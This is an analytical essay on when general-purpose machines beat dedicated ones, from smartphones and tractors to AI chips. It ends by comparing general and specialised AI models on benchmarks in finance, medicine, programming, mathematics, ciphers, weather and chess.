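Surveys also found people using phones in place of the older devices. In 2013 the Consumer Electronics Association, an American trade body, found that smartphones had become the main camera for 78% of people, the main navigation device for 69% and the main music player for 59% (eWeek, 2013). Phones probably didn't start every one of these declines, but they best explain why sales never recovered.

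### Lenses and large sensors

Phones replaced cheap compacts partly because the two had similar optics. A typical cheap compact had a light sensor of about 28 square millimetres, and many recent phones have one of about 70. A full-frame camera's sensor is 864 square millimetres, so it collects about twelve times as much light as the phone's at the same exposure time and lens setting. Phones make up some of the difference by using dedicated circuits in their chips to help combine several exposures, but this works less well if the subject is moving.

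Long lenses are even harder to fit into a phone. A bird photographer might use a 400-millimetre lens at f/5.6, which needs an opening 71 millimetres wide (400 / 5.6), about the width of a phone. Software can enlarge a picture from a smaller lens, but that picture contains less detail.

Interchangeable-lens cameras still lost about two-thirds of their sales between 2012 and 2025. Many of the lost customers had probably never needed such a camera. The 7 million sold in 2025 are close to the film-era peak of 7.5 million in 1982, so the digital boom now looks like a temporary expansion of a fairly stable market. The cameras that remain are also more expensive. Canon News puts the average value when shipped in 2025 at about $712 for a mirrorless camera, the newer type, and about $283 for a DSLR, the older type, which was disappearing.

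Compacts have also recovered a little. PetaPixel's *Camera Shipments Increased for Consecutive Years for the First Time* (2026) reports that shipments rose by roughly 30% in 2025 and that many popular models sold out. Japan's economy ministry thinks younger buyers want them for social media and video. Shipments are still about 2% of the 2010 figure.

The latest camera figures are worse, but phones are an unlikely reason. In October 2026 shipments were 23% lower than a year before. China accounted for about 97% of the net decline so far that year, according to Stout's *CIPA October 2026*. Grigonis's *Camera production dropped by nearly 30 percent* (2026) reports that Japanese camera makers had warned of a shortage of memory chips. Nikon Rumors' *September 2026 CIPA numbers* (2026) shows that compact shipments rose 15% in the first nine months of the year, while mirrorless shipments fell 8%.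 If phones were taking customers again, compacts should have suffered most.

### Games and books

Only 39% of people in the 2013 survey used a phone as their main device for games. A home console can use 200 watts, whereas a phone that used more than a few watts for long would become too hot to hold. Portable consoles don't have that power advantage, but their buttons and sticks let people play without covering the screen with their thumbs.

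ABI Research's *Digital Cameras and Portable Game Players Suffer at the Hand of Smartphones* said that better controls and exclusive games protected portable consoles, and that both Nintendo's 3DS and Sony's Vita had a future. Both had good controls, but Nintendo sold about 76 million 3DS consoles, while Sony sold far fewer Vitas and did not make another console of that kind. Nintendo's next portable console, the Switch, has sold more than 150 million. This suggests that exclusive games mattered more than controls. Exclusive games also help pay for the hardware, because a console maker earns money from every game and can accept a low profit on the console.

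E-readers survived because of their screens. An electronic-paper screen is easy to read in sunlight and uses power only when the page changes, so the battery can last for weeks. But it changes too slowly for good video and usually shows no colour. Putting one in a phone would make the phone worse at nearly everything else, whereas adding a GPS receiver did not.

Some readers also like that an e-reader doesn't show them messages. They can turn off notifications on a phone, but they can just as easily turn them back on. It is hard to know how many people would pay for a separate device for this reason alone, since an e-reader also has a better screen and longer battery life.

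Most people don't need an e-reader's advantages enough to buy one. In the 2013 survey, 62% already used a phone as their main device for reading e-books. An e-reader can remain profitable with a minority of readers, especially for a company like Amazon that also sells the books.

### Calculators and navigation

A free phone app can do everything a graphing calculator can. Texas Instruments has still been able to charge more than $100 for the TI-84 Plus, which it introduced in 2004, because many exams allow calculators and ban phones. The phone's other functions keep it out of these exams, because students could use them to send messages and look up answers.

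This protection lasts only as long as the rules do. Students now take the SAT, an American college entrance exam, on a computer, and the test software includes a graphing calculator. They can still bring a calculator, but they no longer have to own one.

Aviation has a similar division. When pilots fly by instruments alone, regulators require approved navigation equipment, and an approved GPS receiver has to warn the pilot if the satellite signals become unreliable. An ordinary phone doesn't meet those standards. But general-purpose tablets have taken over the work that needs no such approval, and pilots commonly use them to display charts and plan flights.

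Runners, hikers and sailors want a device that survives water, runs for a long time on one charge and works on the wrist or a handlebar. Garmin, an American maker of navigation equipment, moved into such devices as its car business shrank. MIT Technology Review reported that sales in Garmin's car and mobile division fell by 6% in a year, to $1.5 billion, and that the company expected a further fall of 15 to 20%. Garmin also bought a firm that made GPS collars for training dogs.

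TomTom also tried sports watches but gave them up (Fortune, 2017). At the time of that report, sales in the Garmin unit that made golf and outdoor watches were up 46%. The market for sports navigation therefore survived, though not every company stayed in it. The phone was also no longer the only general-purpose rival, because smartwatches from Apple and others could record a run too.

### Norman's information appliances

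Donald Norman, whose account of the home motor appeared earlier, expected almost the opposite of the smartphone. The preface to *The Invisible Computer* (Norman, 1998) describes an "information appliance" as a device for a specific task that has the power of a computer without its complexity. People would own many of them and buy only the ones they needed.

Norman compared the personal computer to a Swiss Army knife because its shape and controls were compromises. He also thought that software made for everyone was bound to become complicated. Microsoft Word had 311 commands in 1992 and 1,033 in 1997, because each one mattered to somebody. He expected separate devices to cope better with interruptions, since a person could put one down and later find the task exactly as they had left it.

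Norman was right that computing would spread far beyond the desktop computer. His *Appliances of the Future* (2002) said the era of the invisible computer had arrived, with computers hidden in offices, homes and cars. In 1998 he had also predicted that digital cameras would dominate photography, which they did about ten years later.

Norman was wrong about how many devices people would want. In *Predicting too early is as bad as not predicting at all*, written in about 2014, he reviewed his forecasts. He had imagined a wall display for weather and traffic and an electronic shopping list, but people got both on their phones. The gardening appliance did exist, as a sensor stuck in the soil, but it sent its advice to a phone. Norman listed smartphones first among the things he had missed. He had predicted an internet appliance but had never thought it would be the phone.

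Norman concluded that timing matters as much as having the right idea. That fits the digital camera, but not the shopping list or the weather display. The forecasts for those two were right about what people would want to do but wrong about the machine they would use, and waiting longer would not have corrected them.

One reason for the mistake is that the touchscreen removed part of the compromise. Norman objected to squeezing every activity into the same screen, keyboard and pointing device. On a phone, each app can fill the screen and draw its own controls, so it can be nearly as simple to use as a separate appliance. It can also keep a half-finished task until the user comes back. But software can't change the phone's shape, so Norman's argument still holds where shape matters, as with a long lens, a game controller or a watch.

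Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, agreed that appliances would multiply but expected them to be as frustrating as the computers they replaced (*The visible problems of the invisible computer*, 1999). Each might be simple, but they would have to work together. An American middle-class home already had about 40 microprocessors, and Odlyzko thought it might end up with 400 devices that all communicated with one another. Someone who takes a photograph and sends it from the same phone doesn't have to make two devices work together.

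Odlyzko also noticed that general-purpose machines help new inventions spread. Mosaic, the web browser that made the internet popular, reached millions of people quickly because they could install it on computers they had bought for other reasons. Under Norman's plan, they would have had to buy a web appliance before they knew whether they liked the web. Apps later spread on smartphones in the same way.

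### What buyers choose in experiments

Norman's case depends partly on whether people like simple products. Experiments suggest that they do, but often only after buying a more complicated one. In *Feature Fatigue*, Thompson, Hamilton and Rust (2005) tested this with digital audio and video players. According to CBS News, they ran three studies with groups of 130 to 190 undergraduates, who rated players with different numbers of features before and after trying them. The University of Maryland's Smith School (2006) reports that 66% preferred the model with the most features before using it, but that 56% preferred a simpler one after trying a virtual version.

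People usually buy a product before they have used it much, so this finding helps to explain why combined devices sell even if they are annoying to use. It is weaker evidence about how satisfied smartphone owners are, because the students used an unfamiliar player only briefly, whereas people use their phones for years and can ignore or delete apps they don't want.

The mix of features matters as well as the number. McCombs School of Business' *Marketers Can Manage 'Feature Creep'* describes a study in which people rated imaginary smart-home systems with many features. Average ease-of-use scores were 4.13 when the features were very similar and 3.56 when they were not. The pattern was the same for smartphones. Yet phones, which combine very dissimilar features, sold in the billions, so either buyers cared more about what a phone could do than about ease of use, or they found it easier to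 use than they had expected.

*Technology Convergence* (Han, Chung and Sohn, 2009) is the study closest to the contest between phones and cameras. In its four experiments, people chose between combined and dedicated products at different levels of performance. At low levels they overwhelmingly chose the combined product, and at high levels they mostly chose the dedicated one. This seems to imply that dedicated cameras should have gained customers as technology improved, but compact cameras lost nearly all of theirs as phone cameras got better.

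The finding fits expensive cameras better, because the people who still buy them care about high performance. Everyone else probably faced a different choice from the one in the experiments. Most people were going to own a phone anyway, and its camera cost them nothing extra. They would buy a $300 compact camera only if the improvement over the phone's pictures was worth $300 to them, and that improvement shrank as phone cameras got better.

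## Which conditions best explain the outcomes?

Compact cameras took better pictures than the first camera phones and sold more than 100 million a year, but phones replaced them. So neither high sales nor better performance is enough to protect a dedicated machine. The table compares nine contests on six conditions that might explain the results.

"Volume" means how much of one job a single owner has, compared with what one machine can do. The improvement rate, generality penalty and changeover cost describe the general-purpose machine, which is listed first in each pair. The entries are rough judgements, and people who know the cases well could reasonably disagree with several of them.

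| Contest | Volume | Different jobs | Improvement | Penalty | Changeover cost | Expensive parts that jobs can share | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools: programmable or dedicated | Low in job shops, high in engine plants | Many in job shops, one in engine plants | Slow at first | High in long runs | Moderate | The machine, but not its fixtures | Divided by volume |
| Tractors: general-purpose or older type | Low | Many | Slow | Low | Low | Engine | General |
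| Home motors: shared or built-in | Low | Several | Moderate | Low for light jobs | High for such short jobs | Motor | Dedicated |
| Early computers: programmable or dedicated | Low for most users | Many | Fast | Low | High, then low | Nearly everything | General |
| Word processors: personal computer or dedicated | High | Several | Fast | Low | Low | Nearly everything | General |
| Supercomputers: clusters or vector machines | High | Many | Fast until about 2005 | Depends on the problem | Low after rewriting software | Chip design | General, later partly reversed |
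| AI chips: CPUs, or GPUs and TPUs | Very high | Few | Slowing | High | Low | Nearly everything | Specialised |
| Factory robots: robots or fixed automation | Low in batches, high on transfer lines | Few in practice | Moderate | High in long runs | High | Arm, but not feeders or tooling | Divided by volume |
| Smartphones: phones or separate devices | Low | Many | Fast | Low for casual use | Very low | Screen, processor, battery | General, with niches left |

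The number of different jobs a machine did comes closest to separating the wins from the losses, but no single condition separates them completely. The home motor did several jobs and still lost.

### Many uses or large uses

Bresnahan and Gambardella (1998), in *The division of inventive labor and the extent of the market*, explain why a larger market can favour either general or specialised tools. When the market grows because more industries want a tool, a general one has the advantage, because its inventor can spread the cost over all of them. Specialised tools are favoured when existing users want more, because each industry can then afford a design that fits its own work.

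Suppose eight industries each have 50,000 similar jobs to do. A dedicated tool for one industry costs $1 million to develop. A general tool costs $5 million, but it fits each industry less well, which costs users an extra $10 a job. Eight dedicated tools cost $8 million, and the general tool costs $9 million including the extra cost to users. If the number of industries doubles, the dedicated tools cost $16 million and the general one $13 million. If each industry's work doubles instead, the dedicated tools still cost $8 million and the general one costs $13 million. Both changes double the market to 800,000 jobs, but the general tool is cheaper only when the number of industries doubles.

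In symbols, the general tool is cheaper if

G + NQd < NF,

where G and F are the costs of developing the general tool and one dedicated tool, N is the number of industries, Q is the number of jobs in each, and d is the generality penalty per job.

The theory also predicts that where general tools are cheaper, a separate firm can specialise in developing them and sell them to many industries. Conti, Gambardella and Novelli (2019) tested this in *Specializing in Generality*, using data on American laser firms from 1993 to 2001. During that period, many states introduced safety rules that made complete laser systems more expensive to produce, so selling lasers to other firms became relatively more attractive. Firms in those states were more likely than firms elsewhere to start selling lasers with many applications if their potential buyers were spreading more evenly across markets. This supports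 the theory for one industry, but it doesn't show whether the lasers that suppliers chose to make did better than others.

The theory fits most of the table. Early computers and smartphones served many small uses, while AI chips serve a few enormous ones. Word processing was a large use, but a personal computer did it almost as well as a dedicated machine, and when d is close to zero, the size of the use hardly matters. Weather forecasting could keep a whole supercomputer busy, but Cray had too few such customers to match the money that personal computer sales raised for microprocessor design.

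The home motor is the theory's clearest failure, because it served several small uses and still lost. Conti and colleagues assume that the owner of a general resource can use it in several markets at once. That is true of a laser design, but one motor can't run a fan and a mixer at the same time, and somebody has to move it between them. The theory is therefore better at explaining which designs firms develop than which machines people share.

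### Where the simple rules fail

High volume favours dedicated machines in factories because the firm that buys the machine also has all the work. Camera manufacturers sold enough to make the design cost per camera very small, but each owner took relatively few pictures and still had to pay for another screen, battery and case. Someone who took 1,500 pictures with a $300 compact paid 20 cents a picture, while a professional who took 100,000 with a camera of the same price would pay 0.3 cents.

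A general-purpose machine can win without improving fast. Tractors improved slowly compared with computers, yet the general-purpose tractor won, mainly because it could do more jobs. Fast improvement isn't always enough, either. For example, as motors got cheaper, sharing one became less worthwhile.

The tractor also shows why a general-purpose machine may arrive late. In a model by Gross, a manufacturer can improve its tractor for wheat, for corn or for both at once. Improvements for both cost more, implements are available at first only for wheat, and competitors soon copy each improvement. Under these assumptions, the manufacturer first improves the tractor for wheat, then makes it more general, and finally improves it for corn. Before the general version appears, an observer could easily conclude that specialised tractors had beaten general-purpose ones.

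In the model, manufacturers also invest too little in generality, because some of the benefit goes to the firms that make implements. This may help explain why International Harvester, which made both tractors and implements, developed the Farmall, while Ford, which left implements to others, had no such project. Gross estimates that if tractors had spread as quickly in corn areas as in wheat areas, about a quarter more Midwestern farms would have had one in 1930. The table leaves out whether any firm can profit enough from a general design to pay for it.

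Easy switching between tasks isn't enough for a general-purpose machine to win, either. CPUs switch between programs almost instantly, but that helps little in a data centre that runs neural networks all day.

### Information and matter

The general-purpose machine took most of the market, at least for a time, in four of the five contests over processing information but in only one of the four over physical work. In *Scale, Scope and the Reuse of Knowledge*, Langlois (1999) suggests part of the reason. A jig is a guide that holds a drill in the right place. The toolmaker works out once where the holes should go, and the jig applies that knowledge to every copy of the part, but it is useful only for that part. A programmer can reuse a piece of software in several programs.

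Copying software also costs almost nothing, whereas a new jig takes metal and a toolmaker's time. Physical objects differ in ways that affect whether a machine can handle them. A processor adds two numbers in the same way whether they represent wages or temperatures, but a gripper that holds a bolt may drop a washer.

Pillai and Kim, in *General Purpose Technologies, Specialization, and Output Growth*, offer a way to measure such differences. Let r(N) be what one supplier would spend on improving an input and adapting it for N users, divided by what the users would spend in total if each did the work alone. Their "coefficient of technological generality" is

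κ = N r′(N) / r(N),

or roughly the percentage change in r when the number of users rises by 1%. If κ is negative, the supplier's relative cost falls as more users join.

Suppose the supplier spends $10 million on work that all users share and $1 million on adapting the input for each user, while a user working alone would spend $3 million. With five users r is 1, and with twenty it is 0.5. If the supplier instead shared nothing and spent $3 million on each user, r would stay at 1 and κ would be zero. Software is often like the first example, and feeding equipment for unrelated parts is closer to the second.

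Pillai and Kim draw on a 1963 history by Nathan Rosenberg, who found that nineteenth-century makers of firearms, bicycles and sewing machines all had to mill, bore and grind metal. They faced similar problems with friction and heat, so toolmakers could take a solution from one industry to another. Similarly, a tractor can be general-purpose because ploughs, harrows and mowers all need pulling. The Jacquard loom, which Langlois calls the ancestor of numerical control, could weave a new pattern from new punched cards.

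Bitcoin miners and the owners of AI data centres do so many calculations that energy and hardware account for much of the cost, and specialised chips reduce both. Whether general-purpose machines do better seems to depend on how much of the work stays the same when the job changes, and how much of each job there is. In information processing, much of the work often stays the same, which favours general-purpose machines, but some jobs are done in large enough volumes to favour specialised ones.

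### The best-supported rule

The rule that fits these cases best compares what an owner saves by sharing a machine with what sharing costs. The general-purpose machine is the better choice if

(n − 1)S > dQ + cK.

Over the life of the machine, n is the number of jobs the owner actually has, S is the cost of the parts those jobs can share, d is the generality penalty per unit of work, Q is the amount of work, c is the cost of each changeover and K is the number of changeovers. The formula assumes that the jobs rarely clash and that the shared parts cost no more than those in one dedicated machine. The improvement rate has no separate term because it changes S, d and c.

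In the earlier example, a household with five appliances saved $40 by sharing one $10 motor. Moving the motor twice a week for ten years would mean 1,040 moves, so sharing would be worthwhile only if each move was less than about 4 cents' worth of trouble. With $2 motors, the limit would be below 1 cent. Switching a phone between jobs takes a few taps and the shared parts are expensive, so sharing is worthwhile for almost any job the phone does well. In an AI data centre, n is close to one and Q is enormous, so sharing saves little and the total penalty is large.

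For a component that one firm sells to many industries, S becomes the cost of a design and n the number of industries. Without changeovers, the rule is then much the same as Bresnahan and Gambardella's theory. The supercomputer case requires this version because the expensive shared part was the chip's design.

The rule doesn't predict how long a change will take. In *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, Olmstead attributes the long period when farms used both horses and tractors largely to the technical limitations of early tractors. Olmstead also analyses the change as a problem of when to replace existing equipment, and concludes that the change came far sooner than people had generally thought. The rule also doesn't account for contests decided by something other than the machines, such as the exam rules that protect graphing calculators. It explains the home motor only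 if inconvenience was the main problem, but Thompson and Spanuth blame the high cost of powerful motors.

### How much nine cases can support

Nine cases can rule out the simplest explanations, because a single counterexample refutes a rule that is supposed to hold everywhere. They give much weaker support to a rule fitted to them. If we scored each of the six conditions for each case by tossing a coin, there would still be a 43% chance that at least one condition matched the outcome in seven or more of the nine cases. If we could also decide afterwards whether each condition was supposed to help or hurt the general-purpose machine, the chance would be about 70%.

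The cases aren't independent either. Five of the nine involve computers, and cheaper chips affected all five. Most of the nine are also well-known contests, and the home motor is the only case in which a general-purpose machine almost disappeared. A fuller list would probably include many more such failures.

In some cases, whether the general or the specialised machine won depends on the level of comparison. The AI chip case could count as a win for generality if GPUs are compared with narrower chips instead of with CPUs. Nineteenth-century toolmakers served many industries, but Rosenberg found that most came to make a narrow range of products, often a single type of machine tool. Langlois gives the example of modern pin machinery, which combines steps that Adam Smith's pin makers divided among several workers. It makes only pins, but in one sense it is less specialised than their tools.

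The scores may be biased, because the person giving them already knows who won. The number of jobs a machine will do is especially hard to judge in advance. Bresnahan quotes a 1978 article that listed uses for the Apple II, an early personal computer, including games, teaching, home budgets and, with future add-ons, control of burglar alarms. The programs that later made personal computers standard in offices came from outsiders. One of them, Michael Shrayer, wrote an early word processor because he needed to print manuals for his other software.

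Some conditions may also be effects of the outcome. Olmstead found that larger farms were more likely to adopt tractors, but also that tractors led to larger farms. Phones similarly gained many of their uses after millions of people had bought them and developers could sell them apps. Cave and colleagues warn that in their five case studies, "historical sequences do not imply causality".

In a fairer test, researchers would choose the contests before looking at the results. They could take every product that an old mail-order catalogue offered in both a shared and a dedicated form. People who didn't know what happened next could score the conditions from documents of the time and predict each winner. The rule would deserve much more confidence if these predictions were clearly more accurate than guessing that the machine with the higher sales at the time would win.

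## Have general AI models beaten specialised ones so far?

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model for finance with 50 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). According to *InvestPhilBench* (2026), Bloomberg trained it on 363 billion tokens of news, company filings and other financial text, plus general text. BloombergGPT clearly beat earlier models on financial tasks. But OpenAI released GPT-4, a general model, the same month.

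*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT, a model specialised for finance. GPT-4 correctly answered about 76% of questions that required calculations from company reports, while BloombergGPT answered 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people, companies and places in loan agreements, scoring 61 out of 100 to GPT-4's 57. A much simpler statistical model, trained only for that task, had scored about 83 several years earlier.

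A bank would usually have done better with GPT-4 than with the specialised financial model. But outside estimates suggest that OpenAI used roughly a hundred times as much computing to train GPT-4, so the result is weak evidence about whether training on financial text helped.

### What counts as a fair comparison

A specialised model can beat the general model it was built from and still be a worse choice for a buyer than a newer general model. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well models find errors in financial documents. Dianjin-R1-7B, which its developers made by fine-tuning the general model Qwen2.5-7B for finance, did better than Qwen2.5-7B. But it scored only 15.8%, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of about the same size. A buyer can simply compare the systems available today, but a researcher testing whether specialising helps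 has to compare systems of the same date, with the same training data, computing budget and tools.

The same thing happens in medicine. *BRIDGE* (2025), a large set of tests based on clinical records, found that most medical language models did worse than general ones, partly because their developers had started from outdated models. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found a similar pattern but warned that this is not evidence against medical fine-tuning, because the models also differed in generation and size.

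Unequal data can mislead in the other direction. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a small model trained only on 60,000 artificial examples of one kind of engineering calculation. The researchers did not fine-tune a general model on the same examples, so they could not tell whether the narrow training helped or whether any model would have learned as much from them.

The answer also depends on what "specialised" means. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was a specialised model from the start. Dianjin is a general model that its developers fine-tuned for one field. Other products leave the general model unchanged and add instructions, search or other tools. One example is Doctorina, a medical system described in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026). If Doctorina beats a general chatbot, that is a success for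 adding such tools or instructions to a general model.

### Medical exams

The best-known contest in medicine used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam.

| Date | System | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Med-PaLM | Specialised | 67% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | General | 81% |
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | Specialised | 86.5% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | General | 90.2% |
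| April 2024 | Med-Gemini | Specialised | 91.1% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 93.9% |

Google made all the specialised models in the table by adapting its own general ones. Medprompt was Microsoft's method for getting better answers from GPT-4 without extra medical training. For each question, software found similar practice questions and showed them to GPT-4 along with solutions GPT-4 had written earlier. It then asked the question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and took the most common answer. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites Medprompt as evidence that prompting alone can match or beat medical fine-tuning.

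The lead changed hands five times in under three years, and each new leader was also a newer model or used more computation per question. The test can no longer distinguish the best systems. Google's clinicians judged about 7% of the questions unsuitable for scoring, so a score in the low nineties is close to the maximum.

Medical models have had mixed results against the general models they came from. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's MedGemma scored 86.2% on MedQA, compared with 74.9% for Gemma 3, the general model it came from. Some of that gain came from letting MedGemma do more computing per question. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) also found that medical versions of Llama 2 reasoned better than the originals.

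*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) used a stricter comparison, with the best prompt chosen separately for each model. Given three example questions, the medical language models beat their general counterparts in about 12% of cases, tied in half and lost in 38%. Some of the gains in other studies may therefore come from using a prompt that suits the medical model.

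Fine-tuning can also do harm. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, understood medical jargon less well than the general version and was more overconfident about it. Its training had made it rely too heavily on the parts of the model that respond to jargon, rather than reorganising its knowledge.

### Medical practice

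Doctors' real questions are a better test than exams, but three comparisons of general models with medical products reached three different results.

- In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, clinicians compared ChatGPT-5 Thinking with two medical systems, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed. They ranked ChatGPT first in 96.4% of their assessments.
- *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* found no substantial difference in how often the same three systems suggested a correct or plausible diagnosis. OpenEvidence put the correct one first slightly more often.
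- Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 American physicians compare answers without knowing which system wrote them. On accuracy, the physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 15%, and saw no difference in the rest. OpenEvidence also beat Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

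Feng and colleagues ran the largest and most careful of the three, but OpenEvidence had several advantages. The 620 main questions came from its own users, who may bring it the kinds of question it answers well. The company also ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted finished it. When the researchers repeated the test with questions from HealthBench, a public set from OpenAI, OpenEvidence still won, but its lead in accuracy fell from 25 percentage points to 14. OpenEvidence therefore probably had a real advantage on short clinical questions in mid-2026, though a smaller one than in the main test. The general models could search the web but had little medical prompting, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

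The type of question may explain part of the disagreement. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the physician Adam Rodman describes using OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model to get a second opinion on a difficult case. The breast cancer result fits that division, but the rheumatology study also used whole cases and found a tie. None of these studies measured whether patients did better, and Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes.

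### Programming and mathematics

In 2024 OpenAI prepared a specialised model, o1-ioi, for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI gave its general model o1 extra training in programming, and its engineers designed a strategy for the contest. The system divided each problem into parts, wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part, grouped the ones that behaved alike and chose which to submit. It scored 213 points out of 600, about the median for contestants. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem instead of the official 50, the score rose to 362, just enough for a gold medal.

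OpenAI's next general model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems with 50 submissions and no strategy designed by engineers. It had learned some tricks in training, such as writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of a fast one. This result shows that the engineers' strategy lost its value within months. The extra training in programming may still have been useful, since o3 was also newer and OpenAI had trained it with more computing power. In 2025 OpenAI entered general models in the same contest and reached a gold-medal score that would have placed sixth among the human contestants.

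General models also overtook specialised ones in mathematics, but the specialised systems stayed closer. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind used AlphaProof, which writes proofs in the computer-checkable language Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five problems and scored 35, enough for gold. Both read the problems in English, wrote ordinary proofs and finished within the contest's four-and-a-half-hour limit.

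Google's model was general, but Google had given it extra training on proofs and some general advice about olympiad problems. Specialised systems improved in the same year. Aristotle, which the American company Harmonic built to write Lean proofs, also solved five of the six problems. General and specialised systems of the same date therefore scored nearly the same. The general models were easier to use, but a computer could check Aristotle's proofs.

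The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes AI as now surpassing human abilities in fields including mathematics and programming. A research proof counts as a win for general models only if the system that found it also does other kinds of work. Such a system is still general if it is connected to a proof checker or run as thousands of copies, but a separate version trained mainly on proofs is specialised.

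### Old ciphers

Researchers were already developing specialised AI models to break historical ciphers when people began solving them with general ones. Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity company, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode a letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. Church told AFP that he needed to learn very little about code-breaking or the period. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), the model took about six hours to read the handwritten symbols from a blurry reproduction in a 1969 journal and break the code, two jobs normally done by different specialists.

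Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October 2026 that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September. He expects some of the rest to stay unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data.

General models have the advantage here partly because each cipher is different. Deciphering one letter may require reading old handwriting, knowing French military history and testing thousands of possible keys, and few owners would pay to develop a dedicated model for a single letter. But nobody in these reports ran the dedicated models on the same letters, so the reports are evidence of which tool people found useful, not which is more accurate.

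The archive of Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris is the opposite case. It has 14,600 pages of Latin written by notaries in a heavily abbreviated script. Historians trained a system to transcribe them, and it gets 88 to 94% of the characters right. Training a system for one script was worth the effort because there were so many similar pages.

### Where specialised systems lead

AlphaFold is the best-known success among specialised models. It takes the sequence of a protein's building blocks, compares it with related sequences from other organisms and predicts the position of every atom. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 protein structures measured in laboratories. In 2020 its median score was 92 out of 100 in the field's main blind test, where about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement. In the test's 2024 round, most of the leading groups built their methods on AlphaFold.

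Google DeepMind's weather model, GenCast, learned from about 40 years of past weather. In 2024 it beat the leading physics-based forecasting system, run by a European centre, on 97% of 1,320 measures. It produces a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip. The European centre began issuing forecasts from its own AI model in 2025.

AlphaFold and GenCast won these contests against other specialised methods, not against language models. The results show that specialised AI works very well in these fields, but they are only indirect evidence that general models would do worse. Within weather forecasting, more general models also compete with more specialised ones. Microsoft trained its Aurora model on many kinds of atmospheric data, then fine-tuned it separately for air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical cyclones. Microsoft reported that Aurora did better than the existing dedicated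 systems at each task.

General and specialised methods have competed directly in chess. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which used the same learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, taught itself chess and beat Stockfish, the leading chess program. In a later match of 1,000 games, it won 155 and lost 6. But Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020, and Stockfish is again at or near the top of the rankings.

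General language models have been far weaker at chess than specialised programs. In August 2025, eight language models played a tournament without help from chess programs. The winner was o3, and Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, guessed its rating at about 1,200. Stockfish, a specialised chess program, is rated around 3,600. Newer models are probably much better, but even one rated 2,600, the level of a strong grandmaster, would on average score only about 0.3% of the points against Stockfish.

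Recommendation systems choose which of millions of videos or products to show each person. They learn mostly from records of what people clicked on, which companies keep private. When researchers gave language models a person's viewing history in words, the models ranked films less well than small conventional systems trained on many people's choices. In 2025 Google reported better results from adapting a Gemini model for YouTube. It gave every video a short code, so that the model could output a video as it would a word, and trained the model on viewing records. The result was a specialised model built from a general one, and it did better than YouTube's existing system at finding videos to recommend.

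Medical images give the clearest comparison, because Sellergren and colleagues tested MedGemma, its general counterpart and a much larger general model on the same images. The scores in the first three rows are percentages of correct answers. The chest X-ray score is an average, and both missed findings and false alarms lower it.

| Images | MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
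| Tissue slides | 71.6 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| Retinas | 75.3 | 20.3 | 27.7 |
| Skin | 71.7 | 66.9 | 81.0 |
| Chest X-rays | 49.9 | 26.2 | 37.0 |

MedGemma beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on every type of image except skin photographs. Skin photographs are common on the internet, while retinal scans and tissue slides are not, so Gemini was probably trained on many more skin photographs. The slides, retinal scans and skin photographs in the test came from the same collections as some of MedGemma's training data, which gave MedGemma an advantage. However, it also won on chest X-rays, which came from a collection it had not been trained on. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so a newer general model might do better.

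The advantage of specialised models looks less secure in an earlier study. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that ready-made medical image models had no statistically significant lead over general ones. After light fine-tuning, the general models beat the best medical model on most of the datasets.

### Specialised language models in science and finance

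*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about laboratory results in chemistry, biology and materials science. The 24 general models averaged 37.3% and the four science models 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and the best science model 29.0%. These results are good evidence about what a laboratory should use today, but weak evidence about whether specialising helps, because the models differed in size and developer and all four science models belong to the Intern family.

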